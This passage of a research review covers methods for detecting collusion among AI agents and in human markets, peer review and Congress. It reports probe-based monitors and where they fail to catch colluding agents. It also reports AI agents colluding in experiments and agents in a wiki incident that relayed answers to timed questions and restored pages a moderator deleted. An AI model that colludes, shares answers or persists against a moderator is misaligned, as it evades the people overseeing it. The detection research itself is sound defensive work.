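One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain without instructions. Over 50 versions of the task, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first experiment. The gain was also small compared with the variation between runs, at 0.29 standard deviations. If the differences follow bell curves with equal spread, each pair of runs adds an average of 0.29²/2 = 0.042 to the log ratio of a colluding pair. An analyst would then need about 110 pairs of runs to outweigh a 1 per cent prior probability of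 collusion.

Coalition advantage also requires the analyst to know who is in the coalition. In Colosseum, the researchers choose the two agents. An overseer of six agents would have to calculate the advantage for 15 possible pairs, and one pair would have the highest value even if nobody colluded. The experiment is still a useful model for setting weights because its control runs show how copies of the same model behave on the same tasks without private contact, so the baseline already includes their similarity.

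### Scoring agents when the coalition is unknown

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) present HELIOS, a framework that tests whether any group of agents is colluding, without assuming that the analyst knows its members. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes an agent's hidden states as input and gives higher scores to agents that resemble known colluders.

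HELIOS then combines the agents' scores. One statistic, Peak Suspicion, is the highest score in the group. Another, Deception Split, is used on the assumption that two of four agents are colluding. It is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. For scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. Rose and colleagues show that each statistic is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test if the scores are independent and follow bell curves. They also discuss averaging the likelihood ratio over every possible coalition, of which there are 11 for four agents and more than a million for 20.

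This search is much easier than finding an optimal partition. Each score describes a single agent, so if the size of the coalition is known, a computer only has to sort the agents by score and take the highest as the most likely members. But the scores don't measure connections between agents, so they can't show who is working with whom, and two separate coalitions of two would look the same as one coalition of four.

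To test the statistics, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes after two of them receive instructions to steer the outcome. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random collusive run a higher score than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC on the main part was 1.00 for all four language models tested.

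The probes also worked on some tasks that differed from those they were trained on. In one, two agents passed information through hidden signals in ordinary conversation, and the best statistic for each model had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. These figures somewhat overstate how well an overseer would do, because the best statistic varied between models and an overseer would have to choose one in advance.

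Detection was harder in six other kinds of task, including code review and news framing. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best method on the model Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38 per cent of the collusive runs. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so even one false alarm would have exceeded the 1 per cent limit.

Rose and colleagues then tested the probes on agents that had not been told to collude. Two agents reviewed each other's work over several rounds, but a software fault kept them from sending each other enough of it for a proper check. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive because at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. Three of the five methods performed at chance, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.51, and the other two reached 0.64 and 0.73. The agents explicitly stated collusive reasoning in only two of the 229 rounds. The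 labels are in doubt because, as Rose and colleagues note, the agents may have shown poor judgement without meaning to collude.

### Agents that refuse to collude

In the main NARCBench tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their committees contained three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. The refusing agents also received a note saying they had decided not to collude, and they turned down the other agents' private invitation.

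A probe trained the way Rose and colleagues trained theirs did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained another probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00. To see what this probe was detecting, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and rescored the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

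The same test on a code-review task and with two other models gave values between 0.75 and 0.80. The fall may be partly because the probe was not trained on replies from colluders or refusers with the instruction removed. However, the probe also flagged 59 per cent of the runs in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted as instructed, compared with 90 per cent of the runs in which they acted on it.

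Mohsin and Rahman also let agents choose whether to collude. In 900 runs, all the selected agents received the same instruction and were told that the decision was theirs; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because they all received the instruction, a probe trained only on these choices could not rely on its presence. The probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, so the hidden states contain some information about the decision. It was still a weak monitor. The best version detected 45 per cent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

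The probes could detect a collusive aim even when the prompt contained no instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on the replies of colluders that had followed their instruction and others on the replies of honest coordinators, then gave them all the same honest prompt. The probe built with refusers separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests it also flagged 21 per cent of the runs with honestly trained agents. It may also have detected traces of the colluders' writing style left by the training.

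Timing also affects the results. After the vote, a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion, without reading hidden states. This rule cannot be used before the vote, and in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for that option before voting. A signed graph built from public messages would therefore contain little evidence in most of these cases, and one built from votes would come too late to prevent the outcome.

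One of Mohsin and Rahman's methods identified the colluding agents almost perfectly before the vote, without knowing how many there were. They attribute this mostly to the colluders being the agents that had the instruction. Similarly, in Berg and colleagues' planted groups, the method found the agents that shared a target. Finding every agent that received a malicious instruction would be valuable after a security breach, but it would not show which of them had acted on it.

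Neither hidden states nor text is reliably better for detecting collusion that arises without instructions. On another set of mutual-review episodes, the Mohsin and Rahman probe performed at chance, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Agents almost never discussed it openly in the similar task that Rose and colleagues ran.

### What a direct test would require

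None of these experiments finds the optimal partition of a signed graph of AI agents. Berg and colleagues come closest, but their weights are unsigned and their method makes one two-way split at a time. Nakamura and colleagues choose the coalition in advance, while Rose and colleagues and Mohsin and Rahman score agents individually. The experiments provide evidence about which signals could be used as weights, but they do not test how well a signed partition would recover several coalitions at once.

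A direct test would need planted coalitions of different sizes among honest agents that use the same models and see the same inputs. It should also include agents that refuse to collude and teams that are allowed to work together. The same agents would also need to do the same tasks without private contact, so that researchers could measure how often each signal occurs between similar but unconnected agents. The researchers could use some runs to set the weights and partition the agents in others. They could then count how many false groups the method produces in runs without collusion, and how many members of each real coalition it keeps together in runs with collusion.

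## Records from markets, institutions and deployed agents

Researchers can plant known coalitions in experiments, but real records rarely include a list of the true groups. The best substitute is a court judgment that names the members of a cartel.

### Auctions with convicted cartels

In 2008 the Turin Court of Justice ruled that eight cartels, with 95 member firms in total, had rigged the city's roadwork auctions from 2000 to 2003. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) used 276 of these auctions to check two tests for coordinated bidding.

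The auctions had an unusual rule that made coordination profitable. Each firm offered a discount on a maximum price. The city dropped the highest and lowest 10 per cent of the discounts, averaged the rest, and then averaged the remaining discounts that were above that first mean. The highest discount below this second mean won. If 50 firms offer discounts of 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 50 per cent, the second mean is 35.5 and the firm offering 35 per cent wins. Ten extra bids of 45 per cent would raise the second mean to 40.2, and the firm offering 40 per cent would win. A group that controls the ten losing bids can therefore steer the contract to a partner.

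The entry test counts how often the members of a suspected group enter the same auctions. The bid test measures how far the group's bids move the winning threshold. Both tests compare the group's result with those of other groups of similar firms, which serve as the null model. The tests found systematic coordination in seven of the eight cartels. The members of the eighth had rarely coordinated their bids and received lighter sanctions. With only eight cartels, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent.

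This check used groups that the court had already identified. It shows that a real cartel can stand out once its members are known, but finding those members among all the bidders is harder.

Conley and Decarolis then studied 802 similar auctions in northern Italy where the groups were unknown. About 4,000 firms bid in their full dataset, making about eight million possible pairs, so they narrowed the search by looking for firms with shared owners or managers, subcontracts, joint bids or nearby addresses. They then tested the entry and bidding of the resulting groups. The search used different data from the tests, so it did not select groups for having suspicious bids. The tests flagged many groups, which by a conservative estimate affected at least 30 per cent of the auctions.

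The Turin cartels competed with one another, and the police found hard evidence that they did not coordinate across cartels. Partitioning such a market into several coalitions therefore suits it better than searching for one large conspiracy. But the partition would not show who was harmed. Conley and Decarolis argue that the coordination probably saved the public money, because independent firms limited to one bid each would have had no reason to offer any discount. The coordination hurt firms outside the groups, which won less often and on worse terms.

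### Learning to recognise rigged bids

Later studies trained classifiers on markets with known cartels. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) plots bids as images in which each point pairs two firms' bids in the same tender. A neural network then learns to distinguish cartel periods from the periods after the cartels ended. This comparison helps separate collusion from lasting similarities between firms, such as location, although costs and competitors may also change over time. In Swiss cases, collusion widened the gap between the two lowest bids and narrowed the gaps between the losing ones.

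*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) uses a graph whose nodes are tenders, not firms. The strength of a link depends on how close in time two tenders took place and on the share of bidders they have in common. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, three of the five firms appear in both, so the share is 0.6. The neural network combines the bid statistics of linked tenders, so one unusual tender has less effect on the result. The paper also reports the accuracy of earlier methods.

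| What the method classifies | Cartels or markets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single tenders | Every bidder colludes | 84% |
| Single tenders | Only some bidders collude | 61–77% |
| Groups of bidders | Switzerland | 87–90% |
| Groups of bidders | Okinawa, Japan | 92–95% |
| Pictures of firms' bids | Same country as the training data | 95% |
| Pictures of firms' bids | A different country | 84% |
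| Linked tenders | Other markets in Switzerland and Okinawa | 91% |
| Linked tenders | Other markets, from a set of twelve | 84% |

The studies used different data, so small differences in the table mean little. But accuracy drops by a large amount when only some bidders collude, which matters for agents because a coalition will usually operate among honest agents. Honest bids distort the statistics of the whole tender. Calculating the statistics for every possible subgroup of bidders instead raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points.

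A classifier with 91 per cent accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. If 5 per cent of tenders are rigged, and the classifier correctly classifies 91 per cent of rigged tenders and 91 per cent of honest ones, only 35 per cent of the tenders it flags will be rigged. Flagging a tender also implicates all its bidders, including any honest ones.

Imhof and colleagues' method did poorly on a cartel in the American milk market, where collusion had hardly changed the distribution of bids. In a Californian market where no court had found collusion, it classified 94 to 99 per cent of tenders as competitive. If no bidders in that market colluded, the false alarm rate was between 1 and 6 per cent.

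None of these studies looks for an optimal partition. An analyst who used such classifiers to set pair weights would need to measure their error rates again in each new market.

### Traders who deal with each other

Stock traders can collude by repeatedly selling shares to one another, which creates a false impression of demand. Sarswat, Abraham and Ghosh (2015), in *Detecting stock market colluding groups with spectral clustering*, looked for such groups in 17 months of trades from India's two main exchanges. For each stock, they gave every pair of traders a weight equal to the average of four scores:

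- the number of trades between the two
- the volume of shares they traded
- the average price of those trades
- the share of their trading partners that they had in common.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The last score can reveal colluders who trade through intermediaries, but it also links strangers. The formula counts each trader as one of their own partners, so if two people have each traded only with the same dealer, their combined list of partners has three names, one of them shared, and they score 1/3. In a market where most people trade through a few large dealers, many honest pairs would have a positive weight.

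The price score rises with the price, but colluders may trade at unusually low prices as well as unusually high ones. A pair that pushes a price down would therefore score low. A score based on the distance from the last market price would fit the suspected behaviour better.

Sarswat and colleagues approximately minimised a measure close to the normalised cut of Berg and colleagues, and chose the number of groups by modularity. They did not look for the highest-value partition because the weights are never negative.

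Regulators then checked the suspected groups for shared addresses, shared telephone numbers and direct transfers of shares outside the exchange. The clustering had not used these details, so they were independent evidence. Sarswat and colleagues report that the clusters included most members of the colluding groups. The detailed results are classified, and the paper does not give the number of honest traders the method wrongly included.

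The published test uses simulated data with groups of 50 and 60 traders hidden among 335, and both groups are clearly visible after clustering. Two members of a hidden group have a 70 per cent chance of a link, with an average weight of 0.5, while other pairs have a 10 per cent chance, with an average weight of 0.2. The expected weight is therefore 0.35 inside a group and 0.02 elsewhere. This large gap makes the groups easy to find, so the test gives little evidence about whether clustering would find a small group that trades cautiously.

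### Collusion rings in peer review

At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid on papers by stating which ones they would like to review. Reviewers who are also authors can collude by bidding on one another's papers and then recommending them for acceptance. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the bids alone can reveal such a ring.

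Jecmen and colleagues started from two datasets of bids that they assumed to be honest. One contains real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 596 reviewers, 398 of whom count as authors. The other contains synthetic bids by 2,483 reviewers, 984 of whom count as authors. They then chose some authors at random and added bids by these authors on each other's papers. In their main graph, a link runs from reviewer A to reviewer B if A bid on at least one of B's papers. A group's density is the share of its possible links that exist.

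Honest reviewers also form dense groups, because people who work on the same subject want to read each other's papers. If some of these groups are as large and dense as the ring, density cannot distinguish the colluders from them. The calculation that a coalition of eight would stand out among 50 agents assumed independent errors, and that assumption fails because shared interests make many links appear together.

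Every algorithm tested on the graph of real bids also failed to find rings of eight to twelve reviewers with every possible link, even though no honest group of eight or more was fully linked. Across both datasets, when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best detector's output overlapped the ring by 31 per cent on average. Overlap is the number of people in both the ring and the output, divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, if a detector returns five of the ten colluders and five honest reviewers, the overlap is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

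The analyst does not know the ring's size, so the detector must compare groups of different sizes. One detector scores a group by the number of links inside it minus one third of the possible links. This score is the value of a coalition in a weighted graph game, where a pair has weight +4/3 if linked in both directions, +1/3 if linked in one and −2/3 if unlinked. A fully linked ring of ten has 90 links and scores 60. A looser group of 30 with half of its 870 possible links scores 145, so the detector ranks it higher.

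Jecmen and colleagues observed this mismatch when they gave the detector ten extra random starting points and it often found groups with a higher value but less overlap with the true ring. Raising the baseline from one third to one half would reduce the looser group's value to zero and leave the ring with a value of 45, but a careful ring with only half of its possible links would also have a value of zero.

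A partition could return both the ring and the looser group if they had no members in common. The analyst would still have to find the ring among many honest groups of researchers with shared interests. Other data could help, such as how well each paper matches a reviewer's past work, and Jecmen and colleagues recommend using it.

In one test on the real bids, 16 colluders made 80 per cent of the possible bids on one another's papers, and no detector found them reliably. Ring members were assigned to review 30 per cent of the ring's papers, and 54 per cent of the colluders had at least one paper assigned to another member. The experiment may understate how hard detection is, because it chose colluders at random and they often work on unrelated subjects. Real colluders are more likely to share a field, which gives them an innocent reason to bid on each other's papers.

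### The same conference with and without collusion

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated rings of this kind after AAAI-27, a large AI conference, reported possible collusion in its bidding in July 2026. Language-model agents played 140 reviewers, 92 of whom were also authors. The simulation formed rings of two or three authors whose work matched one another's expertise, then ran the conference with those agents behaving either honestly or collusively, while keeping the papers and the agents' areas of expertise the same.

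When agents colluded, 72 to 77 per cent of the targeted papers had at least one ring member as a reviewer, compared with 28 to 30 per cent when the same agents were honest. Ring members also scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did.

The honest runs provide a control that real conferences lack. The table gives results from a run with 47 colluders in 20 rings. The last column shows how many of the same 47 agents the detector flagged when nobody was colluding.

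| Detector and bids used | Agents flagged | Colluders among them | Same agents flagged when honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links above a baseline, all positive bids | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Densest group, all positive bids | 77 | 42 | 43 |
| TellTail, all positive bids | 16.7 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| TellTail, strongest bids only | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

TellTail looks for groups with more mutual links than their members' overall activity would predict. Its figures are averages over repeated searches of the same graph.

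These detectors mostly found agents with common interests. Finding 42 of the 47 colluders is weak evidence that the detector can identify collusion, because it flagged 77 agents in total and its output included 43 of the 47 even without any collusion. The 12 colluders among 20 flagged agents are also weak evidence, since 51 per cent of the authors were colluders and a random choice of authors would do nearly as well.

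Using only the strongest bids worked better. In a run with 18 colluders, TellTail flagged 4.2 agents on average, of whom 3.2 were colluders, although only a fifth of the authors were colluding. It recovered at least one complete ring but missed most of the others, partly because each detector returns a single set and the colluders formed eight rings. A partition can return many groups, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

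Their bidding figures give a rough idea of the evidence such a partition would have. Colluders always gave their partners' targeted papers the strongest bid, while honest agents gave it to about 17 per cent of the same papers. One such bid has a log ratio of log(1/0.17), or about 1.8. A strong bid in each direction would add up to 3.5 if the two bids were independent. With a prior probability of 1 per cent, the pair would have about a 26 per cent chance of colluding. That could justify a closer look, but not an accusation. A ring of two has no other internal links to strengthen the case.

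### Open alliances in the US Congress

The cartel, trading and peer-review studies use detectors other than the optimal partition. Samin Aref and Zachary Neal found optimal partitions of real signed data on which members of the US Congress sponsor bills together. Political alliances are legal and mostly open, so their work tests the method on real data but does not test whether it detects collusion.

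Almost every pair of legislators sponsors some of the same bills, so the raw counts of shared bills are almost all positive. Aref and Neal (2020), in *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration*, compared each count with a null model in which legislators choose bills at random, while the number of bills per sponsor and sponsors per bill stay roughly the same. A pair gets a positive link if it shares significantly more bills than expected, a negative link if it shares significantly fewer, and no link otherwise. Two Democrats who shared 242 bills received a negative link, because two such active sponsors would have shared more by chance.

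The significance threshold affects how many of the links are false. The House network for 2013–14 had 447 members and 99,681 pairs. At the 5 per cent threshold of the 2020 study, about 5,000 pairs would be linked even if members chose bills at random. The actual network had 75,771 links, so most of them probably reflect real patterns. Aref and Neal (2021), in *Identifying hidden coalitions in the US House of Representatives*, used a stricter rule that allows a 1 per cent chance of at least one false link in the whole network, and found about 26,000 links for the same session.

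The 2020 study allowed only two groups. Its hardest House network took 13.5 hours to solve, while the much smaller Senate networks took 4 seconds on average. The 2021 study allowed any number of groups and solved an integer program like that of Grötschel and Wakabayashi for 19 House sessions, each with about 445 members. The largest network had 448 members and 31,936 links, and its integer program had more than 27 million constraints. The solver proved the partition of this network optimal in 5.3 hours, and a newer version later took about 10 minutes on a laptop.

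Proving optimality for 448 members is possible partly because the signs in these networks fit a partition so closely. The optimal partition of the largest network has 35 disagreements, or 0.1 per cent of the links. A record of the same size with a sign error rate of 0.2 would contain about 6,400 wrong signs, so we can infer little from these solving times about noisy records.

In every session, the best division into two groups fitted the links better than party membership did, and three groups fitted better still. For the largest network, the number of disagreements fell from 221 with two groups to 38 with three, and adding more groups removed only three more disagreements. Aref and Neal therefore studied the division into three, which usually consisted of a large liberal group, a large conservative group and a third group of between 4 and 69 members.

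The third group is less clearly a coalition. Its members had 21 negative links for every positive one, compared with 2.7 for members of the other two groups. Putting two unlinked people in the same group does not affect the partition's score, because the weight between them is zero. A partition limited to three groups can therefore put people who fit neither large group into the third, even if they have little to do with one another. Aref and Neal note that membership does not necessarily imply cohesion and that their optimal partitions are not unique.

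In most sessions, members of the third group scored highest on effectiveness at passing laws. The partitioning did not use these scores, so this suggests that the group is more than an arbitrary remainder. The evidence is limited because both the scores and the links come from the bills that legislators sponsor. For an investigator, a group held together by common opponents would be much weaker evidence of coordination than one with many positive links inside it.

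### Agents that shared answers on a public wiki

In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of AI agents had used a small German wiki as a message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models working on web research tasks. Over about six weeks they made roughly 18,000 posts, including answers to timed questions, while a volunteer moderator tried to delete them. This incident was separate from the one involving Hugging Face.

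*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public record of 14,591 revisions to 4,579 pages. For the first test, Murtuza counted the pairs of revisions that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours, then compared this count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. The result appeared highly significant (p = 0.0005).

The test was circular, because the list of pairs already excluded any two revisions by the same agent. Each of the 2,286,667 pairs on the list therefore joined revisions by two different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. For example, if a page has three revisions, by agents A, A and B, excluding the pair by A and A leaves two pairs, each with two different agents. If a shuffle changes the order to A, B, A, only one of those two pairs still has different agents, so the count falls to one.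 The real order looks special only because the analyst used it to choose the pairs. With all three pairs on the list, the count is two in every order, and the apparent effect disappears.

Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of pairs from different agents equalled the total. The corrected test lists pairs regardless of author. It covers 606 agents with at least five revisions and leaves out a few general pages that almost everyone edited. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6 per cent) came from different agents.

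A high share is expected with so many agents. If 606 agents were equally active, two revisions chosen at random would come from different agents 99.8 per cent of the time. The real share was significantly lower than the share in the shuffled data. An agent's edits tended to follow its own earlier edits, as they would if it were building up a page in one sitting. The real share remained lower when Murtuza changed the minimum number of revisions per agent.

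In the text of the revisions, however, Murtuza found 4,320 that carried relay messages, 31.6 per cent of the 13,692 revisions in the main analysis. His first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", had found only 33. He then read samples of the posts and built a new list from the terms the agents used, such as "relay", "cohort" and references to numbered rounds. All 132 matches in a sample contained at least one of the stronger terms, which makes accidental matches less likely but does not show how many relay messages the search missed.

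These results are compatible because they measure different things. Editing a page at about the same time is a poor sign of cooperation when one agent can post an answer and another can use it hours later without editing anything. Shuffling names also leaves the pages and times of the revisions unchanged, so if almost every agent in the record uses the wiki to share answers, the shuffled data contain the same clusters of edits. The test can then detect only whether particular agents edit close together more often than others.

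Popular pages would distort a signed graph even more. The wiki's front page had 2,327 revisions from 342 agents. If editing the same page counted as evidence, that page alone would link 58,311 pairs of agents. Adding the front page and seven other general pages to the test raised the number of revision pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Weights based on these counts would mostly reflect which agents had edited the busiest pages.

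In the record, 53 agents also restored pages that the moderator had deleted. This is good evidence that many agents persisted against the moderator's wishes, but each restoration connects an agent with the moderator, not with another agent. Two agents that restored different pages may never have read each other's posts.

A better pair signal would be whether one agent submits an answer that another posted earlier. Such a match is evidence of a relay, provided that matches are rarer among similar models without access to the wiki. An analyst would also need logs of what each agent read and submitted, because the public dataset records changes to the wiki and so misses agents that only read the answers and used them.
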